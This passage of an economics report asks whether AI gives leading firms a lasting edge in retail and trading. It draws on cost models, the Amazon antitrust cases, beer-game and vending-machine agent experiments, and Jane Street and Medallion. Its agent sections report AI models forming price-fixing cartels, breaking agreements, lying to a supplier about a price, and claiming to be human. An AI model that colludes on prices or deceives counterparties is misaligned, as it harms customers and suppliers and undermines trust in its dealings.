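|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $73.33 | 50% | $178 | $178 |
| $54 | $60 | $71.33 | 60% | $300 | $128 |
| $54 | $54 | $69.33 | 50% | $235 | $235 |
| $20 | $60 | $60.00 | 100% | $1,600 | $0 |

A 10 per cent cut in cost raises the leader's profit by nearly 70 per cent but its market share by only 10 percentage points. The leader gains $123, customers gain $55 through lower prices and the rival loses $49, so the three together are $129 better off. Most of the leader's gain is new wealth, though some comes at the rival's expense. When the rival makes the same saving, the leader's profit falls by $65 and customers gain again.

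The leader must cut its unit cost to $20 to become a monopolist that can ignore its rival. At that cost its ideal price is $60, which leaves the rival no profit on any unit. Better forecasts and faster robots are very unlikely to cut a retailer's unit cost by two thirds, since most of that cost is what it pays for the goods.

The result is different if the firms sell identical products, can each supply everyone, and compete on price alone. A firm with a unit cost of $54 can then take the whole market by charging a cent less than its rival's unit cost of $60, and so could a firm with a unit cost of $59. At a cost of $54, the firm sells about 40 units and makes about $240, less than it earns with 60 per cent of the market in the first model. It would prefer to charge $77, but the rival would return at any price above $60.

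Competition in quantities fairly describes industries such as cement or memory chips, where firms build capacity years ahead and cannot quickly serve a rival's customers. Price competition better describes several websites selling the same branded toaster to shoppers who can see every price. Physical shops are somewhere in between, because location makes them different from one another. Walmart's lower costs did not win it every customer in cities with plenty of other shops. In Holmes's demand model, someone who lives next door to a Walmart in a very rural area is almost certain to shop there, but the probability is only 24 per cent where 250,000 people live within five miles.

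### Whether AI favours larger firms

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed, because people on the spot held so much of it. A shopkeeper, unlike a distant executive, might know which customer always buys peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that a firm can send anywhere, and because it lets headquarters process far more of that data.

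Their model compares two arrangements for a group of stores, one in which headquarters owns them and one in which the local managers do. Local managers work harder at learning their neighbourhood's tastes if they own the store, while headquarters is better at coordinating stores with each other. Central ownership is sure to be more efficient when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of stores and *K* is the number whose information headquarters can process. Coordination multiplies the value of extra investment in a store by *λ*, and *α* is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve without headquarters. For a chain of 100 stores with *α* at 0.2, *λ* must exceed 2.4 if headquarters can process information from only 50 stores, but only 1.2 if AI lets it process information from all 100.

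Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of centralisation, though they do not estimate *λ* or *α* for any real chain. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms which invest more in information technology grow larger. Most of this evidence predates modern AI. It is also hard to tell how much of the firms' growth the technology caused, because successful firms can afford better technology.

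The paper also describes conditions that favour leaving decisions to local people or machines. Local staff keep an advantage where a decision depends on reading a customer's face, or on rare situations for which an AI system has little data. Local control is also better when a reply from headquarters would come too late, or when conditions are changing fast. Contracts between AI systems cannot cover every situation, so some systems may need the authority to act alone. Privacy, competition and licensing laws can prevent centralisation even where it would be efficient, and customers may prefer a human decision. For now, AI also makes mistakes that a shopkeeper would not, as Anthropic found when a model it put in charge of a small shop failed to make a profit.

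The argument is about who should own a set of stores and doesn't predict which company will win. If every chain can rent the same model, they may all centralise without taking market share from each other. Independent shops might still lose customers to the chains, unless they can rent an AI system with the knowledge of a large chain's buyers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that their argument favours local ownership when headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to pass on to local managers, though they expect the benefits of coordination to outweigh this where stores depend heavily on one another.

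### Why buildings protect a lead better than software

Software companies sell forecasting and warehouse systems to any retailer. When Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva, rivals lost only one supplier, and other manufacturers began selling similar robots. A rival can buy most of what it needs to forecast well long before it can copy a network of warehouses. Walmart took 33 years to reach its last state, Vermont, and labour unions and other opponents have tried to use local planning rules to keep its stores out.

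A new company with much better AI therefore cannot quickly use it to deliver goods cheaply. A retailer with a good logistics network can stay ahead even if its software is ordinary. Among retailers, an AI lead is worth most to one that already owns a large network of warehouses, because it can immediately apply a saving of 0.5 per cent to hundreds of billions of dollars of sales and spend the profits on more warehouses.

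Suppliers also limit the leader's power because they have good reason to keep other buyers, even less efficient ones. A manufacturer that shares its plans with one giant customer can produce more efficiently, but it can hardly refuse that customer's demand for lower prices if the customer buys half its output. The independent merchants who sell on Amazon can also use Walmart's marketplace, or set up their own websites with the help of companies such as Shopify. Two lawsuits accuse Amazon of ensuring that merchants cannot safely charge less on other sites, which would reduce the pressure these alternatives put on Amazon.

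### The antitrust cases against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 19 states are suing Amazon, alleging that it illegally created a monopoly. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon, FTC debate central questions in antitrust case*, they claim that Amazon searches the internet for lower prices and punishes merchants who offer them, and that it coerces merchants into paying steep fees for its warehousing and delivery. Amazon denies this and argues that some of these policies lower prices and help merchants.

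The two sides also disagree about how broadly to define the market, which matters because Amazon's share is smaller in a broader market. The FTC says that Amazon dominates the markets for "online superstores", which sell a broad range of goods on the internet, and for services to online merchants. Amazon replies that it competes in a broader market, where a customer equipping a kitchen can buy the toaster from Amazon, the blender from Target's website and the microwave in a department store.

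The FTC alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which of its price increases other online shops would follow, and that this cost Americans more than $1 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* quotes Amazon as saying that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Amazon says it used Nessie to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and abandoned it several years ago. If the FTC is right, Amazon profited from predicting its competitors' behaviour without making anything cheaper.

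California sued Amazon separately in 2022. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* says that merchants who charge less elsewhere can lose the "Buy Now" button on their Amazon listings. In April 2026 a state court refused to rule for Amazon without a trial.

That trial was due to begin on 19 January 2027, but a judge called a January start unrealistic. Amazon and the FTC then argued over whether the federal trial could still begin in late March (Koenig, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, 2026). The federal judge refused to delay the federal trial (Koenig, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, 2026).

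A week later Amazon asked the judge to throw out the claims about Project Nessie and its delivery business (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*), and the FTC opposed the request. On 4 December economists for both sides briefed the judge, who will decide the case without a jury, and disagreed about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). Even if the FTC wins, Amazon might keep both its warehouses and its shop, because US agencies have so far failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Koenig's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* (2026).

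## AI agents that manage stock and run shops

Better forecasts save a retailer only a fraction of one per cent of its sales, but a manager also decides what to order, what to charge and which suppliers to trust. If a company's AI made all these decisions far better than its rivals did, the company might gain much more. Researchers have tested how close AI is to this by having language models run simulated supply chains, as well as small shops, some of which were real. The models work as agents, carrying out a job over many steps by placing orders, sending emails and setting prices themselves.

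### The beer game

The beer game dates from the 1960s, and business schools still use it to teach supply chain management. Four players each run one business in the chain, which consists of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player chooses how much beer to order from the next stage up, and the factory chooses how much to brew. Storing beer costs money, and so do orders that a player can't yet fill. The players want to keep the chain's total cost low, but they cannot talk to each other. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

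In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Suppose every stage keeps one week's sales in reserve and assumes that the latest order will repeat. Leaving delays aside, the retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 4 more to enlarge its reserve, for a total of 12. The retailer's order has risen by 8, so the wholesaler orders 12 + 8 = 20. By the same rule, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68, an increase of 64 cases in response to customers buying 4 more.

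A week later the retailer needs only 8 cases, so the wholesaler has too much in reserve and orders 4, while the distributor orders nothing and the factory stops brewing. Orders swing more at each stage up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Delays make it worse, because each stage needs a bigger reserve to last until the next delivery. If each stage kept two weeks' sales in reserve, the factory would brew 324 extra cases. Human players also make mistakes, such as forgetting about beer already on its way and ordering it again. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes how they panic and hoard.

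*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing all four players with language models cut total costs by up to 67 per cent compared with human teams. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cut of up to 80 per cent. The human teams came from 12 Georgia Tech classes with more than 100 students in all.

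Model generation mattered most. Without help, the older GPT-4o mini ran up about twice the students' costs, while GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 per cent lower. The last two percentages are approximate, because they imply different average costs for the students (about 5,900 and 6,900). Each model in the table played the same 25-week game 30 times.

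| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The winner, Qwen-3 4B, is a small open-weight model that runs on an ordinary laptop, so a company that used it would gain no lead over its competitors. Students are also an easy baseline to beat. Long and colleagues cite research showing that students play about as well as professional managers, but professionals at large companies do not order by instinct. Walmart's software was already writing restocking orders in 1991. The experiment does not measure the saving over a good conventional ordering program, which would be smaller.

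### Why the agents fail, and what fixes them

GPT-5 mini beat the students on average, but its worst game cost more than the average student team's. Long and colleagues attribute this to "agent bullwhip", in which a model given identical demand and instructions orders slightly different amounts each time it plays, and these differences grow from stage to stage and week to week. The orders varied even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts did not help, which suggests the models lacked a sound rule for ordering and were not just making random slips.

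A spending limit, which stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing an enormous order, cut average costs by 3 to 41 per cent, depending on the model. Telling every stage what customers were buying that week cut them by 7 to 38 per cent. A five-week history with some analysis helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the stronger models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone.

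Extra training worked best. The researchers had copies of Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games, then adjusted the model to make the decisions from the lower-cost games more likely. One shared model learned from all four positions in the chain, and each position then used its own copy without communicating with the others. Training a separate model for each position, using only that position's costs, made the chain perform worse than with no extra training.

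This result favours companies that control or can observe a whole supply chain. Walmart could train one model across several stages, while an independent wholesaler sees only its own costs. But the advantage may not be very secure, because Long and colleagues did all their training in simulated games with invented demand, and a wholesaler that could estimate its partners' costs might do the same.

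Agents did worse in *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, from the company Happily.ai. Directed by Claude Opus 4.8, they incurred 2.6 times the costs of human teams over 32 weeks, and at one point the factory ordered ten times what customers wanted. This appears to be a single game, so it is weak evidence of average performance, but it shows that a much more capable model can still set off the bullwhip effect. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) uses a modified beer game to study how much freedom a company should give such agents. On the evidence so far, a firm would be unwise to let them place large orders without a limit.

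### Running a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Willison's blog post *Project Vend* lists the model's tools, which included a notebook, web search, control over prices and a way to message customers on Slack.

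The model lost money. Anthropic's employees talked it into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For a second phase, Anthropic switched to a newer model and added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve plans. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways fell by half, and the shop began to make money. Since Anthropic changed the model and the management together, it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

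A similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did badly in December 2025. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it started with $1,000 and ruined itself by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

These tests were harsh because the customers were journalists and AI researchers, who enjoy tricking a machine. But any shop that gives a discount to anyone who argues well would soon attract customers who try to trick it too.

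### A simulated year with a vending machine

Real shops are too slow and too varied for comparing dozens of models, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The site costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model cannot pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

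The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five or six runs. The table lists successive models from three developers. The newest scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6: $8,018 | GPT-5.5: $7,524 | Grok 4.3: $35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7: $10,937 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | Grok 4.5: $3,887 |
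| Claude Opus 5: $11,182 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 5.5: $9,235 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

The best score has risen by about $820 a month, and Chinese models are about 111 days behind Western ones, close to the average lag of open-weight models. But leading in general ability does not guarantee a good score. Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422, although its predecessor, Fable 5, had taken the overall lead in June.

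GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol also shrinks once model fees are subtracted. Running the machine for a year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which cuts Astra's advantage from $1,087 to $381. Astra's average is uncertain by about $1,070, so a shop owner has no clear reason to prefer it.

Astra, the best model, made about a quarter of what a good strategy could earn, which is an estimated $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000. One machine has only so many customers, so a company would need thousands of machines to make large profits. If OpenAI kept Astra to itself and used it to run 10,000 machines, its advantage over Claude Opus 5 would bring in about $43 million a year, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. OpenAI would also need 10,000 good sites, and their owners could charge more than $2 a day.

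Simulated earnings are a poor guide to real ones. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invented businesses and ran them on the internet. The 15 businesses on its page had made a total of 12 sales and lost a total of $2,742. They include a Christmas website and a printer of same-day funeral programmes. Finding a product that strangers want to buy is much harder than restocking a machine that people already walk past.

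### Competition and price-fixing

Vending-Bench also has an arena, in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four games, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Competition cut GPT-6 Sol's earnings to 27 per cent below what it had made alone, and Grok 4.7 earned 25 per cent less than it had alone.

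Some models tried to avoid this by fixing prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to raise prices, including bottled water to $3. Suppose water costs $1 a bottle and two machines share 100 customers a day. At $3, each machine makes 50 × $2 = $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.90 and wins every customer, it makes 100 × $1.90 = $190 that day. If the other retaliates the next day and both end up charging $1.10, each makes only $5 a day. Compared with staying at $3, the seller that cut its price gains $90 on the first day and loses $95 every day after, so two sellers who expect quick retaliation both do better by keeping the price high.

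Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating with each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) studied programs much simpler than AI agents, which learned to set prices by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the two then gradually returned to the high price. Learning this took a huge number of practice rounds, more than a real shop could run.

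Language models are trained on text about price-fixing, so they can propose it on the first day. These attempts do not always succeed. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), one agent opened at a price of 70, well above its costs, and sold nothing because a rival charged 40. The arena models also often broke their agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces.

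Opus 5 wrote at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements, but later proposed similar arrangements. When models make deals by email, a court can read the emails. Programs like those of Calvano and his co-authors leave no such evidence, and a law against agreements is harder to apply to them because there is no agreement.

Cartel formation has risen and fallen as models have improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to affect collusion at least as much as the model's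 ability does.

A cartel makes all its members richer at their customers' expense, so it doesn't help the best firm overtake the others. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock. This would have let it dictate the competitor's prices, and could have helped it overtake its rivals. Opus 4.6 had already sold chocolate bars to struggling rivals at a large markup. A supplier in this position has economic power, though here on a tiny scale.

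Lying to suppliers was another source of profit. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying $1 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. This profit came entirely at the supplier's expense. Lying is apparently not needed for a high score, since Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest score, never lied.

### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

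Most owners would rather ask an AI for advice than hand over the business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested such advice with 640 small businesses in Kenya. The trial ran from May to November 2023 and included food sellers, farms and car washes, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A random half of the owners could question an AI adviser on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, then the best model available. Four in five had never used such a tool before.

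The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically clear effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did just over 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. At those rates, a strong business earning $200 a month would rise to about $230 and a weak one earning $100 would fall to about $92, so the strong business would go from earning twice as much as the weak one to two and a half times as much.

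Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but Otis and colleagues concluded that the groups differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Results for subgroups are less reliable than those for a whole sample, and owners who start out ahead may also have more money to spend on a good idea. Still, the finding suggests that access to the same AI can widen gaps between firms.

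GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and newer models would probably give fewer bad suggestions. In the vending machine simulations, models have become much better at running a business by themselves. But the problem in Kenya seems to have been that struggling owners chose poorly from a list of ideas, and the simulations don't test whether they would now choose better.

### What a manager can keep from rivals

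AI clearly improves the parts of a manager's job that are mostly calculation, such as deciding how much to reorder or comparing thirty suppliers' prices. But a company will find it difficult to build a lasting lead on these tasks, because they are also the ones its rivals can automate most cheaply. Anyone can run GPT-6 Sol through a simulated year of shopkeeping for $104.

Private information is harder to buy than access to an AI model. AI agents playing the beer game, a supply chain simulation, saved money when they knew what customers were buying that week. In a real supply chain, the retailer decides who sees that information. A firm with better data gets better answers from the same model, so cheap AI can make an existing advantage in data more valuable.

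Relationships with suppliers also matter more in a real business than in a simulation that ends after a year. A wholesaler who catches a customer inventing quotes can ignore the next one, or serve other customers first when stock is short. A manager known for paying on time may get credit that a more skilled negotiator cannot.

A strategy also needs someone with the authority to carry it out. A model can recommend closing half a company's shops, but only the owners can approve that, and the shops' managers may resist. The leading firm may lose much of the benefit of its model's better advice if its managers ignore that advice, while a rival with a weaker model and a decisive boss acts first.

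Advice can also lose its value when competitors receive it too. Suppose a shop would earn $100,000 a year on a busy street and $60,000 on a quiet one. A model that advises two rival chains without considering how their choices affect each other will recommend the busy street to both. They will then split the trade and earn at most $50,000 each, less than either would have earned alone on the quiet street. A better model would account for the rival's likely choice, but if both chains use it and give it the same facts, it has no obvious basis for recommending a different street to each. A chain can avoid this problem by signing a lease on the busy street first, because its rival's model will then recommend the quiet street.

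## Jane Street and Medallion: how far a trading edge can grow

A trading firm can turn a better forecast into money within seconds, without shops, warehouses or delivery vans. An AI lead that lasts only a few months should therefore be worth more in financial markets than almost anywhere else. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own money, and Renaissance Technologies, which runs the Medallion hedge fund, have made more money from prediction than almost anyone else. Both were using statistics to do this long before today's AI models existed, so their records show how far such an advantage can grow before it stops.

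### How a market maker earns money

Jane Street is mainly a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy from anyone selling and sell to anyone buying. If a share is worth $50, it might offer to buy at $49.99 and sell at $50.01, earning a cent on each share it buys or sells.

A market maker risks trading with customers who know more than it does. Suppose 100 customers trade one share each. Ninety-eight of them have ordinary reasons, such as needing cash, and the market maker earns 1 cent from each, or 98 cents in all. The other two know that the price is about to move 50 cents in their favour. After its 1 cent per trade, the market maker loses 49 cents to each of them, which wipes out the 98 cents it earned from the rest.

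A firm whose software predicts one of those two movements in time to change its prices makes 49 cents instead. It can then offer slightly better prices than its rivals and attract their ordinary customers, which leaves the rivals with a larger proportion of well-informed traders. A small lead in prediction can therefore win a market maker a lot of business.

Jane Street is particularly known for trading exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and whose shares trade on an exchange. If an ETF's shares sell for $100.10 while the assets behind each share cost $100, a market maker can buy the assets, exchange them with the fund for a new share and sell that share for a 10-cent profit. Many ETFs hold bonds that rarely trade, so the firm that best estimates what those bonds are worth gets most of these opportunities.

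### Where Jane Street's $39.6 billion came from

Jane Street made $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with about 3,500 employees, or $11.3 million per employee, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). Trading revenue is what a firm makes from its trades before subtracting staff pay and other running costs. JPMorgan Chase, the bank that came closest, has far more staff and customers. Jane Street's figures come from company documents or unnamed people, because the firm does not publish its results.

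| Firm | Trading revenue, 2025 | Figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion in the first quarter; over $40 billion by the end of July |
| JPMorgan Chase | $35.8 billion | |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion in the second quarter |

Jane Street's total includes gains from long-term investments as well as from trading. The firm owns stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, whose value rose sharply. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that these stakes lifted the firm's profits and that $15.5 billion of the year's revenue came in the last quarter. Without knowing how much of the total came from investments, we cannot tell how far Jane Street is ahead of its rivals in trading.

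The firm also has more freedom to take risks. According to VCCircle, it has no outside investors, so it can take large positions and hold them until they pay off. VCCircle adds that part of the firm works like a hedge fund and holds assets for weeks or months. Some of its revenue therefore comes from having capital and being able to wait. Retained profits add to that capital, so the firm can earn more by reinvesting even if its forecasts don't improve.

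Results for 2026 show that trading firms' revenue depends heavily on market conditions. Hudson River Trading's revenue in one quarter was almost as much as in all of 2025, and $7.4 billion of it was profit, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports that Citadel Securities more than tripled its revenue from a year earlier. When prices swing widely, investors trade more and market makers charge more for the risk of dealing with them. Rivals are unlikely to all improve their forecasts in the same quarter, so when their revenues jump together, the cause is probably largely the market.

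Then in July Jane Street lost about $15 billion, more than a third of what it made in all of 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026), this was its first losing month since 2016, and the total of over $40 billion already includes the loss. So the firm must have made more than $55 billion in the first six months.

Jane Street lost $15 billion in July. *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) blames the firm's stake in an AI-focused hedge fund. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes only part of the loss to that fund and its bets on Asian shares. According to an internal memo quoted in *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the firm lost largely on the same trades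 that had done very well in the second quarter. So some of the second-quarter profits came from holding shares that happened to rise. Jane Street says its short-term trading is more profitable than ever, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

Central banks also noticed the loss. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have asked large banks for more information about their lending to firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities, according to Dnews' *Αυστηρότεροι έλεγχοι στις τράπεζες σε ΗΠΑ και Βρετανία*. If the central banks think a bank is taking too much risk, they can make it hold larger reserves, which would make borrowing more expensive for its trading clients. This makes a trading firm that depends on borrowed money easier to restrain than one that trades only its own money.

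### What perfect knowledge would earn

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985), the economist Albert Kyle worked out how much a trader could make by knowing exactly what an asset is worth. His model has three kinds of participant:

- One trader knows the asset's true value, perhaps from brilliant analysis or from a company's stolen accounts.
- Other people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as saving for a pension.
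- A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders, and sets the price at its best estimate of the value given that total. Competition prevents it from making a profit.

The informed trader must hide its orders among other people's, because the more it buys, the more the total suggests good news and the higher the market maker sets the price.

Suppose everyone expects a share to be worth $50, but the true value typically differs from that by $2 (the standard deviation). Other people's purchases and sales mostly cancel out, but typically leave an imbalance of 1 million shares. In Kyle's solution, the informed trader buys 500,000 shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds $50. With a typical gap of $2, it therefore trades 1 million shares, as many as the typical imbalance in everyone else's orders.

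The market maker knows all this but cannot tell whose orders are whose. If it sees net purchases of 1 million shares, its best guess is that half came from the informed trader. The informed trader buys 500,000 shares when they are $1 too cheap, so the market maker raises the price by $1. The price impact is therefore $1 per million shares of net buying.

If the share is really worth $52, the informed trader's choices look like this when other people's orders cancel out:

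| Shares bought | Price paid | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $50.50 | $1.50 | $750,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $51.00 | $1.00 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,500,000 | $51.50 | $0.50 | $750,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $52.00 | $0 | $0 |

The trader does best by buying until the price has moved half way to the true value. Averaged over all the values the share might have, its expected profit is

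½ × *σ*ᵥ × *σ*ᵤ,

where *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value and *σ*ᵤ is the standard deviation of other people's orders. Here that is ½ × $2 × 1,000,000 = $1 million. The trader cannot expect more than this, although it knows the future value exactly and may have unlimited money. Greater intelligence would not help, because there is nothing left to know about this share.

Real forecasts are far from perfect. A forecast whose correlation with the true value is 0.05, where 1 is perfect, earns 5 per cent of the maximum, or $50,000. An AI model that raised the correlation to 0.1 would double those earnings, and no model could increase them more than twentyfold.

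Diffusion reduces the leader's profit more in trading than in retailing. If a second trader has the same perfect knowledge, each tries to buy before the other's orders push up the price. Each then expects to make about $471,000, which is less than half of what the first trader would make alone. With ten such traders, each expects to make about $57,000.

The profit comes from the losses of people who trade for other reasons, since the market maker breaks even. In the model, these people keep trading however much they lose. Real investors would trade less or go elsewhere, which would lower the maximum further.

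Kyle's model describes the part of Jane Street's earnings that comes from predicting prices better than others do. It does not explain everything the firm makes from serving customers, because the market maker in the model earns nothing.

### More markets and more time

A trader can raise the maximum by using its method on more assets. If it earns $50,000 a day from each of 1,000 shares, over 250 trading days it makes

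$50,000 × 1,000 × 250 = $12.5 billion.

A firm can therefore make billions of dollars from a very weak forecast if it applies the forecast widely enough. But the shares of 1,000 companies offer fewer than 1,000 separate opportunities, because many of them rise and fall together. For example, a market maker that sees heavy buying of one bank's shares will raise the price of other banks' shares too.

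Having more time to trade raises the profit in two ways. If the trader can keep a piece of information secret for four days instead of one, the typical imbalance in other people's orders doubles from 1 million shares to 2 million, just as a retailer's forecast error doubles over four weeks, and the maximum profit doubles to $2 million. In Kyle's model, a trader who spreads its purchases continuously over a period also earns twice as much from the same information as one who places a single order, because it buys its first shares before the price has moved far.

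Forecasts over longer periods are also worth more per trade, since a share's price can change much more in a month than in a minute. But they are harder to make, and a trader can test them far less often. Predicting the next minute gives a trader hundreds of results a day from each share, while a forecast for the next year takes a year to check.

Extra capital does not raise the maximum profit, because the trader's wealth does not appear in Kyle's formula. This weakens the reinvestment loop, since chips and data centres can widen a trader's lead only by improving its forecasts or letting it trade in more markets. Hudson River Trading seems to be trying this. Its head of AI expects the firm's computing capacity to increase dramatically next year, according to Hedgeweek.

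### Medallion's limit

Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982, launched the Medallion fund in 1988. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman estimated that the fund returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after fees from 1988 to 2018, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. The fund is secretive, so these figures are reconstructed, but nobody has published a longer record of such high returns.

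Medallion made this money by using a small edge many times. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, as saying the firm was right 50.75 per cent of the time. Someone who makes 100 independent $1 bets at those odds can expect to gain $1.50, but chance will typically move the result by $10 in either direction. After 1 million bets, the expected gain is $15,000 and the typical deviation is only $1,000. Because losses were so unlikely to accumulate, Medallion could safely borrow several times its own capital, which multiplied its returns.

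If Medallion had been able to reinvest all its profits and keep earning 39 per cent a year, $10 billion would have grown to about $270 billion in ten years and more than $7 trillion in twenty. Instead, Renaissance held the fund at around $5 billion for most of the 2000s and around $10 billion in the 2010s, and paid out the profits. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by 2005, so that only current and former employees and people close to them could invest.

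This is what a firm should do if Kyle's reasoning is right. Once a fund has enough capital to use its edge fully, an extra investor's money adds nothing to the profits but takes a share of them. Greed alone would also explain why employees wanted the fund to themselves, but not why they kept it so small. If another $10 billion would have earned 66 per cent, they could have left their own profits in the fund.

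Renaissance manages much larger sums for outsiders in separate funds that hold shares for longer. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained about 76 per cent, while the largest of these funds lost around 20 per cent. The same firm ran both with access to much of the same talent, but its best methods evidently did not work with the amounts of money that outsiders wanted to invest.

Medallion has kept its edge far longer than any AI developer has kept the best model. Rivals can train on the answers a developer sells, but they can see only a fund's trades, which it mixes with everyone else's. Medallion's methods could spread mainly through staff who leave, and Renaissance gives its staff a strong reason to stay by letting them invest in the fund. It also sued two scientists who had left for Millennium, a rival hedge fund.

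Taxes have limited how much the owners can keep. In 2021 current and former Renaissance executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion, according to press reports, to settle a dispute with the US tax authorities over Medallion's use of options to turn short-term gains into long-term ones. That is about 7 per cent of the profits Zuckerman counted.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

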